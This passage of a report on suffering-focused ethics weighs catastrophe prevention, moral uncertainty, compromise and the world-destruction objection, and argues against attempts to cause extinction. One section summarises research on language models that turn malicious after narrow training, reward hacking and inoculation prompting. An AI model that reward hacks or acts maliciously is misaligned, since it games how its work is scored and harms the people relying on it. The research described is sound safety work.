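Someone still has to show that the disruption would make things worse. War between the leading AI powers is the clearest case, because it would damage the cooperation that a slowdown requires. The effect of a financial crisis is much less certain. AI companies depend on heavy investment, and Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News. A crash could slow the race by cutting off this money, but it could also make governments more hostile to one another or lead companies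 to abandon expensive precautions. If the slowdown outweighed these harms, k would be below 1.

### Possible benefits of catastrophe

Tomasik lists several ways in which a catastrophe might improve the long-term future, though he considers some of them extremely speculative. People who have suffered may care more about suffering, and many of the people he knows who care most about reducing it have lived through trauma or depression. An economic setback might give humanity more time to think about dangerous technologies, but it could also leave fewer people with the leisure to do so, and he finds the net effect very unclear. A civilisation that rebuilt without large reserves of oil and minerals might be more democratic. Some political scientists think such reserves encourage authoritarian rule, though other researchers dispute this.

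A shared danger might also bring rivals together. In the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, two hostile groups at a summer camp became friendlier when they had to work together on problems that affected both. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War partly to prevent another world war. Tomasik nevertheless thinks harm more often leads to further harm, as when each side in a war takes revenge for the last attack. People can also cooperate against a danger before it strikes, so a catastrophe isn't necessary to bring them together.

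He insists that nobody should support a catastrophe, even if these benefits outweighed the harms. Many people care deeply about preventing disasters, and acting so drastically against their wishes would be unwise by any sensible standard for living with others. People with suffering-focused views should instead look for improvements that everyone can accept. He adds that they should probably still oppose catastrophes when doing so takes very little effort or money.

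### Shelters and other recovery measures

Tomasik's argument supports preventing disasters but not helping humanity recover from them. Disaster shelters and space colonies would do nothing to prevent the war and confusion that follow a catastrophe, but they would make it more likely that humans survive to settle space. They might also make catastrophes more likely if people felt protected and took greater risks. Tomasik makes a possible exception for measures that also do a lot to maintain order after smaller disasters.

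Under this test, preventing a catastrophe replaces r × k × S with S, which may be higher or lower. A shelter raises r without preventing the catastrophe, so expected suffering rises unless k falls enough to offset this. In the invented example with a k of 1.2, a shelter that raised r from 80% to 90% would increase expected suffering from 144 units to 162. To avoid an increase, it would also have to lower k to about 1.07, perhaps by preserving good institutions as well as people.

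Gloor is slightly more confident that recovery measures are harmful than he is about preventing catastrophes, because recovery measures would make space settlement more likely in a world that might be worse than ours. He acknowledges that real measures often have several effects. For example, developing foods that can feed people after a nuclear war could let survivors rebuild from a less desperate position, which may be safer. Such foods would also prevent some of the disruption if they stopped a famine from turning into a collapse. A total utilitarian who expects the future to be good would support both the shelters and the foods.

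### Stability and survival in practice

In 2018, Gloor tentatively concluded that preventing nuclear and biological catastrophes does not improve stability enough to make up for the increased chance of space settlement, though he found the question hard to assess and said new insights might change his conclusion. DiGiovanni agrees that such catastrophes make advanced technological futures slightly less likely, but he worries more that survivors might have worse values and still develop powerful technology. He thinks preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation could be promising.

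These verdicts differ less than they seem to, because DiGiovanni's applies to a narrower group of disasters. A nuclear war between two AI powers would badly damage cooperation and probably leave survivors, so both r and k would be high. An engineered pathogen might drive countries apart less than a war would, and it might kill everyone. Someone could accept Gloor's doubts about biological risks and still agree with DiGiovanni about great-power war.

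Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive is about 50% as large as the benefit of preventing extinction. They have in mind a wide range of moral views, most of which count both effects as good. If the same proportions applied to a view on which only suffering counts, the benefit would cancel half of the harm from making settlement more likely. But the proportions could easily differ, because the 50% figure depends partly on how much they value a future with humans in it.

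Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that much work against extinction promotes coordination, peace and stability. Some of it directly improves relations between countries. More specialised work, such as nuclear non-proliferation or surveillance for dangerous pathogens, can build cooperation within one field and make countries less afraid of attack. They expect projects that concentrate on one risk to have a smaller and less certain effect on stability, though such projects are often more neglected. DiGiovanni replies that people who mainly want coordination should usually promote it directly, and Tomasik also prefers direct work on international cooperation and on agreements about AGI. A crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing, for instance, would lower the risk of war but have little effect on the risk of an engineered pandemic. A pathogen surveillance network would reduce both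 fear between governments and the chance that a pandemic kills everyone.

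## Allowing for moral uncertainty and for other people's values

So far in this report, whether a disaster shelter or an alignment project is worth supporting has depended on which moral view a person holds. But many people are unsure which view is right, and everyone shares the world with people who disagree with them. Both facts can change what a person should do.

### Two ways to act when unsure

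In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several procedures for people who are unsure about morality. The one with the most support among philosophers, maximising expected choice-worthiness, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. A person scores each option by each view's standards, multiplies each score by their credence in the view (how likely they think it is to be right) and adds up the results.

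Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament, an imagined body in which each moral view is given delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. When Bostrom (2009) sketched this idea in public, he called it a metaphor that was probably not "literally and exactly correct".

Suppose a donor has 20% credence in total utilitarianism and 80% in the view that only suffering counts. The donor can fund disaster shelters, worst-case AI safety, or diplomacy to slow the AI race. The values in the table are invented.

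| Project | Value to a total utilitarian | Value if only suffering counts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster shelters | 1,000 | −10 | 192 |
| Worst-case AI safety | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| AI diplomacy | 700 | 35 | 168 |

Maximising expected value favours the shelters, although the donor thinks there is an 80% chance that they do harm. If the future could hold so many happy people that every figure in the total utilitarian column were a thousand times larger, it would favour the shelters even if the donor's credence in total utilitarianism were only 0.02%. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. It can favour suffering-focused views too. If someone has 1% credence that no amount of happiness can compensate for torture, this view might determine almost everything they do.

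In the parliament, 20 delegates represent total utilitarianism and 80 represent the other view. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote. Without a deal, the shelters would have a 20% chance and worst-case AI safety an 80% chance, which gives an expected value of 240 for the total utilitarian delegates and 30 for the others. Diplomacy is worth 700 to the first group and 35 to the second, so all the delegates vote for it. The option with the most votes then wins outright, so that an unpopular option cannot win by luck.

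Multiplying the total utilitarian column by a thousand would not change this result, because each group of delegates compares the options only by its own standards. Credence still matters, because if total utilitarians had fewer than 10 delegates, the others would do better by refusing the deal, and worst-case AI safety would win.

Maximising expected value also requires a common unit for different moral views. The views themselves don't provide one, and there is no accepted way to find one. Suppose someone thinks exchange rates of 1 and 100 are equally likely to be right. If a unit of happiness is equally important on both views, a future with happiness H and suffering S scores H − S on one and H − 100S on the other, which average to H − 50.5S. If a unit of suffering is equally important on both, the scores are H − S and H/100 − S, and the average implies an exchange rate of about 2. A future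 in which 5% of people are miserable and the rest are happy is bad at a rate of 50.5 and good at a rate of 2.

The parliament avoids this problem but can give inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who follows the parliament from one choice to the next could end up with a series of decisions that is worse, according to every view, than another series they could have chosen. Putting all of life's decisions to a single vote would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think some inconsistency of this kind is almost unavoidable if we want to avoid fanaticism.

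Neither procedure is reliable enough to settle a close case, but both favour projects that do fairly well on every view a person takes seriously, such as diplomacy in the example. Gloor similarly advises people who are completely unsure between upside-focused and downside-focused views to mostly fund projects that are good on both kinds of view. He would have them fund a project that is harmful on one only if it does much more good on the other.

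### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

Nick Bostrom has argued that uncertainty about our ultimate aims is a reason to keep humanity alive. Later generations may understand ethics better than we do, and could decide whether to fill space with happy people, settle it cautiously or stay on Earth. Extinction would remove all these choices. The benefit of keeping them open is called option value.

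Gloor thinks people often overrate this argument. If wise and altruistic people control the future and are willing to change course, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge. Someone who works only on survival and leaves suffering to later generations is therefore relying on them in the futures where help is least needed.

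*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a philosophy master's thesis, makes the same objection, arguing that option value exists only if our descendants would be both able and willing to change course. A civilisation that cannot coordinate, or does not care, will continue on a bad course whatever it learns. The option could also be misused, since a small group might be able to end humanity even when the future looked excellent.

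A calculation with invented numbers shows how small the benefit might be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that our descendants will be both able and willing to change course, in which case doing so reduces future suffering from 10 units to 2. Otherwise, the future contains 100 units. The option to change course then lowers expected suffering from 64 units to 60.8, or by 5%.

Someone certain that only suffering matters gains little from this argument. On their view, survival could be better than extinction only if our descendants relieved suffering that would exist without them. Otherwise, the best our descendants could do is cause no suffering, which extinction would also achieve.

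The argument is stronger for someone who is unsure whether happiness also counts. Suppose they think total utilitarianism and the view that only suffering counts are equally likely to be right. To them, settlement by careless descendants is worth +40 if total utilitarianism is right and −200 if only suffering counts, an average of −80. Wise descendants would discover which view was right and settle space only if it were total utilitarianism. Settlement would then be worth +100, so survival under wise descendants is worth +50 on average. With these invented figures, survival is worth preserving if the chance that wise people will be in control is above about 62%. The figures also assume that the two views share a common unit, so the problem with exchange rates applies here too.

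Gloor accepts several parts of the case for option value. Some risk of suffering would remain even after careful reflection, and our descendants could reduce it. They might also discover something that changes the assessment, such as a great deal of suffering elsewhere that only an advanced civilisation could relieve. And if people who reflect for a long time come to value the creation of happy lives, that may be a sign that the future will contain many of them. Gloor concludes that option value is not enough to make extinction risk a top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views, but that it becomes highly relevant as that credence grows.

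Bostrom also wanted to improve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to act on it. Gloor's objection does not apply to this part of the argument. In the last example, raising the probability that wise people are in control makes survival more valuable, however low or high that probability was at first. This work also helps someone who cares only about suffering, because it makes careless settlement less likely.

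### Gains from compromise

People who are sure of their own view still have to deal with others who reject it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that people with different values can often get more of what they want by making a deal than by fighting for complete control.

He imagines that deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most wild habitats disappear. The two groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on the future. Each has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

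But the ecologists may care more about species variety and large animals than about the number of insects. The groups could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, while preserving some of every species. If this compromise is worth 60 to each side, both prefer it to a gamble on total control.

The same reasoning applies to space settlement. Suppose that total utilitarians, if they won, would settle space rapidly and without safeguards, an outcome they value at 100 and a suffering-focused group values at 0. If the suffering-focused group won, it would leave space empty, which it values at 100 and total utilitarians value at 0. Settlement under strict safeguards might keep 90% of the happiness and prevent 90% of the suffering, so each side would value it at 90. If both sides are equally likely to win, both should accept this compromise.

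A weaker group has to settle for less. If the suffering-focused group has a 5% chance of winning, total utilitarians expect 95 from fighting and will refuse a deal that gives them 90. They might accept looser safeguards that sacrifice 3% of the happiness and prevent half of the suffering. They would get 97, and the suffering-focused group would get 50 instead of the 5 it could expect from a fight. All these figures are invented, but they show why a small group can gain much from compromise if others can provide what it wants while giving up little.

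Tomasik himself takes this approach to space settlement, but he warns growing movements not to accept too little too early. He compares them to start-ups deciding whether to sell. Waiting also has risks. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and two years later its stock market value was lower than that.

Compromise does not always offer a gain. If each side values half of space exactly half as much as all of it, and both want to use it for similar purposes, dividing it equally is no better than tossing a coin for it. Some people might even prefer the coin toss, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. His example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half the maximum.

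Deals can also fail when both sides would gain. Each side may overestimate its own strength, or refuse on principle to trade something it considers sacred. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control should take some of the money that would cancel out and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this. Agreements would be even harder to make and enforce once people had settled distant galaxies. Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiation across our local supercluster would take 110 million years, so he thinks the easiest time to agree is before anyone leaves. Conflict and mistrust after a war would make that early agreement harder to reach.

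The most important limitation is that a bargain based on power takes account of animals and artificial minds only if some of the bargainers care about them. Tomasik acknowledges that "might makes right" in these deals and sees no way around it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more hopeful. It considers the most likely route to a near-best future to be partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade or compromise. In such a future, a minority that cared about artificial minds could trade with people who were indifferent to get those minds protected.

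A more speculative argument for compromise applies even if the two sides never meet. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains other people who reason much as we do but have different values. If a suffering-focused person helps total utilitarians, that is evidence that a total utilitarian on some distant planet, facing the same argument, will help people with suffering-focused values. *Implications of ECL* (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds") concludes that upside-focused and downside-focused people should take good opportunities to help each other and avoid seriously harming each other's aims. It suggests that they should give each other's values at least 10% as much weight as their own, though this figure is a personal guess. The argument works only if people should treat their choices as evidence about what strangers will do, which many decision theorists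 deny.

### The charge of world destruction

Compromise matters especially to suffering-focused people because many critics think their views are dangerous. These critics usually point out that strong negative utilitarianism implies it would be right to painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth. Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 against his own theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version of the objection in 1958.

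Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, develops the reply that total utilitarianism faces similar objections. Suppose the world is a paradise of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with machines whose total welfare would be 1.01 trillion. A total utilitarian must approve. Strong negative utilitarianism doesn't require the killing, since there is no suffering to prevent.

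The replacements don't have to suffer less than the people they replace. If the killing increased suffering by 10 units and happiness by 11, total utilitarianism would require it, while strong negative utilitarianism would forbid it. Knutsson finds this implication more objectionable. He thinks killing is easiest to justify when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit a murder, and much harder as a way of creating happier people.

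A total utilitarian could answer that their theory at least permits destruction only if something better replaces what is lost, while negative utilitarianism would call for destroying a paradise to prevent one brief pain. Which implication seems worse depends largely on whether the reader already thinks happiness can make up for suffering. Johan Gustafsson rejects negative utilitarianism, but according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, he grants that objections with a parallel against classical utilitarianism have "little force" in a comparison of the two theories. He offers new objections that he thinks have no such parallel, and the center argues that they do.

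Someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong in both cases can reject both theories. Häyry (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism in *Exit Duty Generator*, basing it on needs to try to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

### Risk-averse total utilitarians

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that even total utilitarians who expect the future to be good can face a version of the problem if they are averse to risk. Many people would rather have 30 units of something good for certain than a 50% chance of 100 units, although the gamble has an expected value of 50. Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to treat the fate of humanity the same way, by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

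He supposes that a donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which reduces extinction risk, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. The table gives his assumed values and probabilities if the donor does nothing. One unit is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
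| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and the probabilities of the other futures in proportion. Since the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one, someone who maximises expected value should support the Happy Future Fund. The donation is worth about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life.

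A simple risk-averse rule reverses this. The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Under this rule, the 50% gamble for 100 units is worth 25, so 30 units for certain is better. In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion, while the long miserable future's weight rises to about one in 5 million. The miserable future therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the happy one. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation makes both less likely, so donating is better under this rule.

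The result depends on Pettigrew's invented probabilities and on how averse to risk the person is. Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject total utilitarianism, or consequentialism more generally, and he takes no position on what people should conclude.

Pettigrew argues for being risk-averse in moral decisions partly because many of the people affected are risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that these people's attitudes should count in this way. They also note that our choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about risk. They imagine someone who can have a child now or later. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. A child born later would be certain of a satisfactory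 life but would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours not waiting, so whichever choice the parent makes, the child's attitude implies that it was wrong.

These objections don't help a total utilitarian who is risk-averse by their own judgement, for whom the practical objection is more important. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that preventing a long miserable future directly, for instance by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism, may be more effective. If two projects reduce the probability of misery by the same amount, replacing misery with a good future is better than replacing it with extinction, however risk-averse someone is. This answers Pettigrew's argument only if such projects are available and effective. A donor who could choose only between Pettigrew's two charities would still face the problem.

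### Why suffering-focused writers oppose raising extinction risk

Suffering-focused writers oppose attempts to cause extinction for several reasons. Some are matters of principle that would apply even if an attempt were certain to succeed, and others depend on facts about the world.

On any view that recognises the rights of living people, killing eight billion people would violate those rights even if it were painless and prevented future suffering. Gloor's view of morality combines care for those who suffer with a duty to respect other people's goals in life. Care might favour an empty universe, but the duty would rule out extinction for as long as people want humanity to continue. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the human species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably favour ending it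 at some point.

A strong negative utilitarian cannot treat rights or wishes as important in themselves, so their reasons against trying to cause extinction have to come from the likely consequences. The strongest reason is that an attempt could make things worse than they are now. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think people are very unlikely to choose extinction, since everyone would have to stop having children. Any real attempt would therefore involve violence, and if it failed, the survivors might build a crueller world. Knutsson adds that the technology most likely to kill everyone is advanced AI, which could then fill space with suffering minds. Even if an attempt succeeded, wild animals would probably remain, and another civilisation might settle space instead.

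Someone who cares only about suffering also has a practical reason to cooperate. They need other people's help to get safeguards for artificial minds, and few people would make agreements with a group that might try to kill them. On other views, including those based on a social contract, cooperation is a matter of principle.

Plans to cause extinction would also damage efforts to reduce suffering. Knutsson discusses the argument that others would notice something was wrong with a person willing to kill everyone and stop trusting them. That distrust could spread to people who work peacefully to reduce suffering. This gives suffering-focused people a reason to become people who would never consider such an act, not merely to hide their willingness.

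Moral uncertainty is a further reason against causing extinction, because extinction is irreversible and causing it would be wrong on most other moral views. In a moral parliament, delegates who cared only about suffering could get much of what they wanted from work on s-risks, without an act that nearly every other delegate considered monstrous. But the strength of this reason depends on how much credence a person gives to other views. It is also weaker if the person maximises expected value across moral views, because a view on which enormous future suffering is at stake could dominate the calculation.

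In practice, these reasons support each other. Someone who doubts that aliens will ever settle space, for example, could still expect an attempt at extinction to fail, destroy trust and make the future worse. Together, the reasons make a very strong case against trying to raise extinction risk, even for a strong negative utilitarian. But they don't answer the original thought experiment, in which success is certain and there are no side effects. Knutsson makes a similar point about utilitarians who adopt a firm rule against killing. The rule may prevent them from killing everyone, but their theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it had the best consequences.

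These reasons count much more against raising extinction risk than for paying to reduce it. A person can refuse to endanger humanity and still spend their money on preventing s-risks. Gloor nevertheless thinks efforts to prevent extinction can be part of a fair compromise, because so many people care deeply about humanity's survival. He thinks that, in return, targeted work on s-risks, such as those from AI, should partly offset the expected harm to downside-focused values.

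## Ranking AI risk and stability against other work

A project can reduce expected suffering and still be a poor use of money. A crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing might make a terrible future slightly less likely, but the same money might prevent more suffering elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* prioritizes problems that are large, neglected and solvable, and estimates that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact more than 100 times.

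The size of a problem depends partly on moral values. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. If only the present matters, the second war is about 1% worse. 80,000 Hours considers it far worse because it also prevents all future generations. Someone who counts only suffering may think the first war is worse.

Neglect is usually a reason to expect good opportunities, but DiGiovanni points out that a problem may be less neglected than it seems. For example, few people work on political polarisation to reduce s-risks, but many work on it for other reasons. Anthis suggests in *Brief Thoughts on the Prioritization of Quality Risks* that neglect can also be a drawback, because so few people try to improve the quality of the long-term future that each may achieve less than they would in a larger group.

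### Two people with the same forecasts

Suppose a total utilitarian and someone who counts only suffering agree on every forecast. They are comparing projects that would each make a human-guided future one percentage point more likely and a different future one point less likely. The table gives invented amounts of happiness and suffering for each future, and the gain each person expects from the project that makes that future less likely.

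| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Gain to the total utilitarian | Gain if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-guided settlement | 100 | 2 | – | – |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | +0.98 | −0.02 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 10 | +1.08 | +0.08 |
| Conflict-ridden future | 50 | 50 | +0.98 | +0.48 |

The total utilitarian values the human-guided future at 98 and the misaligned one at −10, a difference of 108, and 1% of that is 1.08. The other person compares 2 units of suffering with 10, a difference of 8, so the same change is worth only 0.08.

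The total utilitarian values preventing each of the three outcomes about equally, so they should fund whichever project reduces the probability of its outcome most per dollar. The person who counts only suffering wouldn't fund extinction prevention at any price. They value preventing the conflict-ridden future six times as much as preventing misaligned AI, but they should still choose AI safety over peace work if it would reduce the probability of its outcome more than six times as much per dollar.

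At an exchange rate of 100, the gains are −1 for preventing extinction, +9 for preventing misaligned AI and +48.5 for preventing the conflict-ridden future. The three rank in the same order as when only suffering counts. Preventing extinction is worthwhile at any rate below 50.

The gain from preventing misaligned AI is the least secure of these results. If the human-guided future contained 12 units of suffering instead of 2, preventing misaligned AI would be slightly harmful when only suffering counts, but preventing the conflict-ridden future would still be worth 0.38.

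Ajantaival compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery in which some of the prizes are terrible. People who disagree about buying more tickets can still agree to improve the ones they already have. In the example, both people gain from preventing the conflict-ridden future, so working on that is a natural compromise.

### How the main options compare

The next table applies the earlier arguments to the main kinds of work. The total utilitarian in the table expects the future to be good. People with finite exchange rates may fall between the two columns.

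| Work | Total utilitarian | If only suffering counts | Who holds these views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | Very valuable | Probably good, since it leaves time for precautions and makes conflict less likely | Tomasik and DiGiovanni favour it; Vinding doubts that a pause would help overall |
| Worst-case AI safety | Good, until researchers have dealt with the obvious worst failures | A leading priority | Gloor, Ajantaival and the Center on Long-Term Risk |
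| General alignment | A leading priority | Unclear | 80,000 Hours ranks AI risks first; Gloor considers alignment neutral or slightly positive without special precautions |
| Peace between great powers | Very valuable | Probably good if a war would leave survivors | Tomasik favours direct work on cooperation; DiGiovanni finds preventing the most divisive catastrophes promising |
| Pandemic and nuclear prevention | Very valuable | Unclear, possibly harmful | 80,000 Hours supports pandemic prevention; Gloor tentatively doubts that either kind helps |
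| Recovery measures | Valuable | Probably harmful | Gloor and Tomasik are sceptical |
| Wider moral concern | Good, but perhaps less urgent than survival | Probably good, with some risk of backfiring | Anthis ranks it above preventing extinction; Ajantaival recommends it |
| Present suffering | Good, but small beside the far future | Good, and a priority if long-run effects are unpredictable | 80,000 Hours considers it urgent but ranks AI higher |

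The two views agree most about worst-case AI safety, AI coordination and peace. A total utilitarian may still prefer to fund something else, because the worst outcomes are improbable. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the future to be very good. But these s-risks may be easier to prevent than misalignment.

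DiGiovanni also distinguishes targeted work, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, from broad work, such as making political institutions more stable. Targeted work has fewer ways to backfire because it affects fewer things, while broad work could help in a wider range of futures, including unforeseen ones.

### What suffering-focused organisations work on

In February 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to put most of its research effort into work that would build its reputation and expertise in the wider AI safety community. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the center's experiments that year concerned the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. Training a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it act maliciously in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.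 The center collaborated on the original paper and also found that the effect can arise from examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and even from training data that contain no misaligned behaviour.

The center led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. The center reports that Anthropic found the method effective at preventing reward hacking and the resulting emergent misalignment.

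A malicious AI might cause suffering deliberately, so research on emergent misalignment bears directly on s-risks. But OpenAI, Anthropic and many others also study it, partly because a malicious model is a problem on almost any moral view. If they would do much of the remaining work anyway, an extra researcher at the center adds less than you might expect from the small size of the s-risk field.

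Fewer people are likely to take up the center's other projects. In unpublished experiments, its researchers tested whether training a model on constant-sum games makes it spiteful. In these games, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a model might learn to value its opponent's losses for their own sake. The center was also drafting policies that would make AI companies' future systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. It planned to turn these drafts into concrete requests in 2026 and to hire up to three more researchers for its experiments.

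In a third project, "strategic readiness", the center examines whether its own work on personas and safe Pareto improvements might increase s-risks, and under what conditions that work would be safe. For example, it has studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. The center planned to hire one researcher for this project in 2026.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Ajantaival's article, takes a more philosophical approach to s-risks. Ajantaival lists five ideas with substantial support among people who work on s-risks: building a movement, promoting concern for suffering, promoting cooperation, working on worst-case AI safety, and safeguarding against malevolent people. The list is not the organisation's programme, and Ajantaival says there is no consensus on which ideas are most promising.

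Ajantaival recommends keeping many risk factors fairly low instead of trying to eliminate one. Poor diet and lack of exercise can each make several diseases more likely, and Ajantaival expects risk factors for s-risks to be similarly broad and to make one another worse. Sadism, for instance, is more dangerous when sadists have power over advanced technology. If terrible outcomes always needed several factors at once, eliminating any one factor would prevent them. The advice therefore assumes that elimination is impractical, as it probably is for sadism and war.

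### The debate over extinction and better futures

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on whether, "on the margin", it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. Participants voted on the question and could change their votes during the debate.

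Commenters in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) often agreed about what mattered but disagreed about what anyone could do. Several thought improving the future was more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Others replied that few people were working on improving the future, so more opportunities remained. Michael St Jules put little weight on creating future beings for their own sake, but he still favoured improving the future because an astronomical number of beings might live in it. Participants were still giving opposite answers on the last day.

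The votes are hard to interpret because the question defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth. If a misaligned AI killed every human and then settled space, that would count as survival. In a post on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page, the philosopher William MacAskill warned that, under this definition, most AI safety work increases the value of futures in which we survive. He expected few people who understood the question to vote for preventing extinction. At least one participant ignored the definition and voted on the ordinary meaning of "extinction", so two people with the same opinion could have voted on opposite sides.

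Greg Colbourn also objected that the votes meant little unless readers knew how likely each voter thought extinction was. He put the chance above 50% within five years unless people intervened, and expected many opponents to change their votes if they accepted that estimate. Another contributor to the forum argued that few projects clearly serve one aim without the other. The participants chose to take part, so even a clear result would not have shown what effective altruists in general believe, let alone people with suffering-focused views.

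### Whether anyone can predict long-run effects

All these rankings depend on people being able to tell whether a project would make the far future better or worse. Philosophers call the inability to do this "cluelessness". DiGiovanni acknowledges that s-risks may depend on things that people alive today cannot know. A small improvement now might have no lasting effect, or might eventually do harm.

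We can ignore some of our uncertainty about long-term effects. Giving up a seat on a train might change who is born a century from now, but we have no reason to expect this to make the future worse rather than better. Cases are harder when there are strong reasons on both sides. For example, preventing a nuclear war would make it less likely that a crueller civilisation settles space, but more likely that some civilisation does. The r × k test gives an answer only if people can estimate both effects.

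People also can't list every effect that matters. Someone in 1900 who ranked projects by their effect on the far future would probably not have considered industrial chicken farms or artificial minds. Someone today who expects to have similar gaps may be unable to justify any single estimate of a project's effect. Suppose, to use invented figures, they think an AI treaty could prevent up to 5 units of suffering or cause up to 3, and have no reason to prefer any number in between. Learning that the treaty was 0.1 units better than they had thought still wouldn't tell them whether it would help. This differs from a fair coin toss between equal gains and losses, where even a tiny bonus would make the bet worth taking.

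During the debate week, David Mathers commented that he had no idea how to answer the question. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this was the most honest answer for someone who tries to help everyone impartially. This is a serious objection because larger stakes don't overcome it. A bigger future increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

DiGiovanni's guide suggests that one way to manage with less foresight is to avoid getting locked into conditions that lead to s-risks, since people then need to predict events only until those conditions become permanent. They still need to know which conditions are worse. Permanent rule by a sadist would very likely be worse than most alternatives, but it is much less clear whether misaligned AI would cause more suffering than human-guided AI.

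The guide also suggests putting later generations in a better position to prevent s-risks, since they will know more about the dangers. DiGiovanni's example is promoting a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. This seems safer than choosing a detailed plan for later generations, but it assumes that people today can tell what would help or hinder them.

Anthis argues that a project can have lasting effects even if nothing it creates survives. A peace agreement between great powers might collapse within a decade but inspire other countries to make peace. Its effect disappears only if the world returns to the course it would otherwise have taken, for instance because the agreement provokes an equally strong movement against peace. This argument counters the claim that long-term work requires permanent institutions, but it doesn't show that the unforeseen effects of a peace agreement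 are good on balance.

Magnus Vinding, as summarised by Ajantaival, points out that people in games, business and politics often cannot predict outcomes but still know some good strategies. A chess player, for example, cannot foresee the final position but knows that losing a queen for nothing is usually a mistake. But chess players learned this from millions of finished games, and we have no such record for the far future. The argument is stronger for avoiding great wars, which have a long record of causing further harm, than for deciding how to align the first superintelligence.

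People who only partly accept these replies have reason to prefer projects with few ways to backfire, and to fund research into when it is safe to act. Ajantaival similarly warns against acting prematurely, because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does.

### The case for relieving present suffering

Work on present suffering has measurable results. 80,000 Hours reports that one campaign to persuade companies to stop using eggs from caged hens cost about $85 million over ten years. Hundreds of companies in the United States and the European Union agreed, which has spared about a billion hens from cages, at about 8.5 cents per hen. The change added one to three cents to the cost of an egg. 80,000 Hours also cites charities identified by the evaluator GiveWell that can save a child's life for about $3,000.

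These estimates can be wrong too. 80,000 Hours once relied on a comparison of health treatments that overstated the effectiveness of the best one. Researchers found and corrected the mistake, and the best treatments remained far better than average. Nobody could correct an estimate of suffering in a distant galaxy this way.

Someone who counts only suffering would value these results differently from most donors. Saving a child's life counts only through its effects on suffering. It spares the family grief, for example, but the child will also suffer later in life. Hens outside cages still suffer, but probably less. This view therefore favours relieving severe pain and improving farm conditions over saving lives as such.

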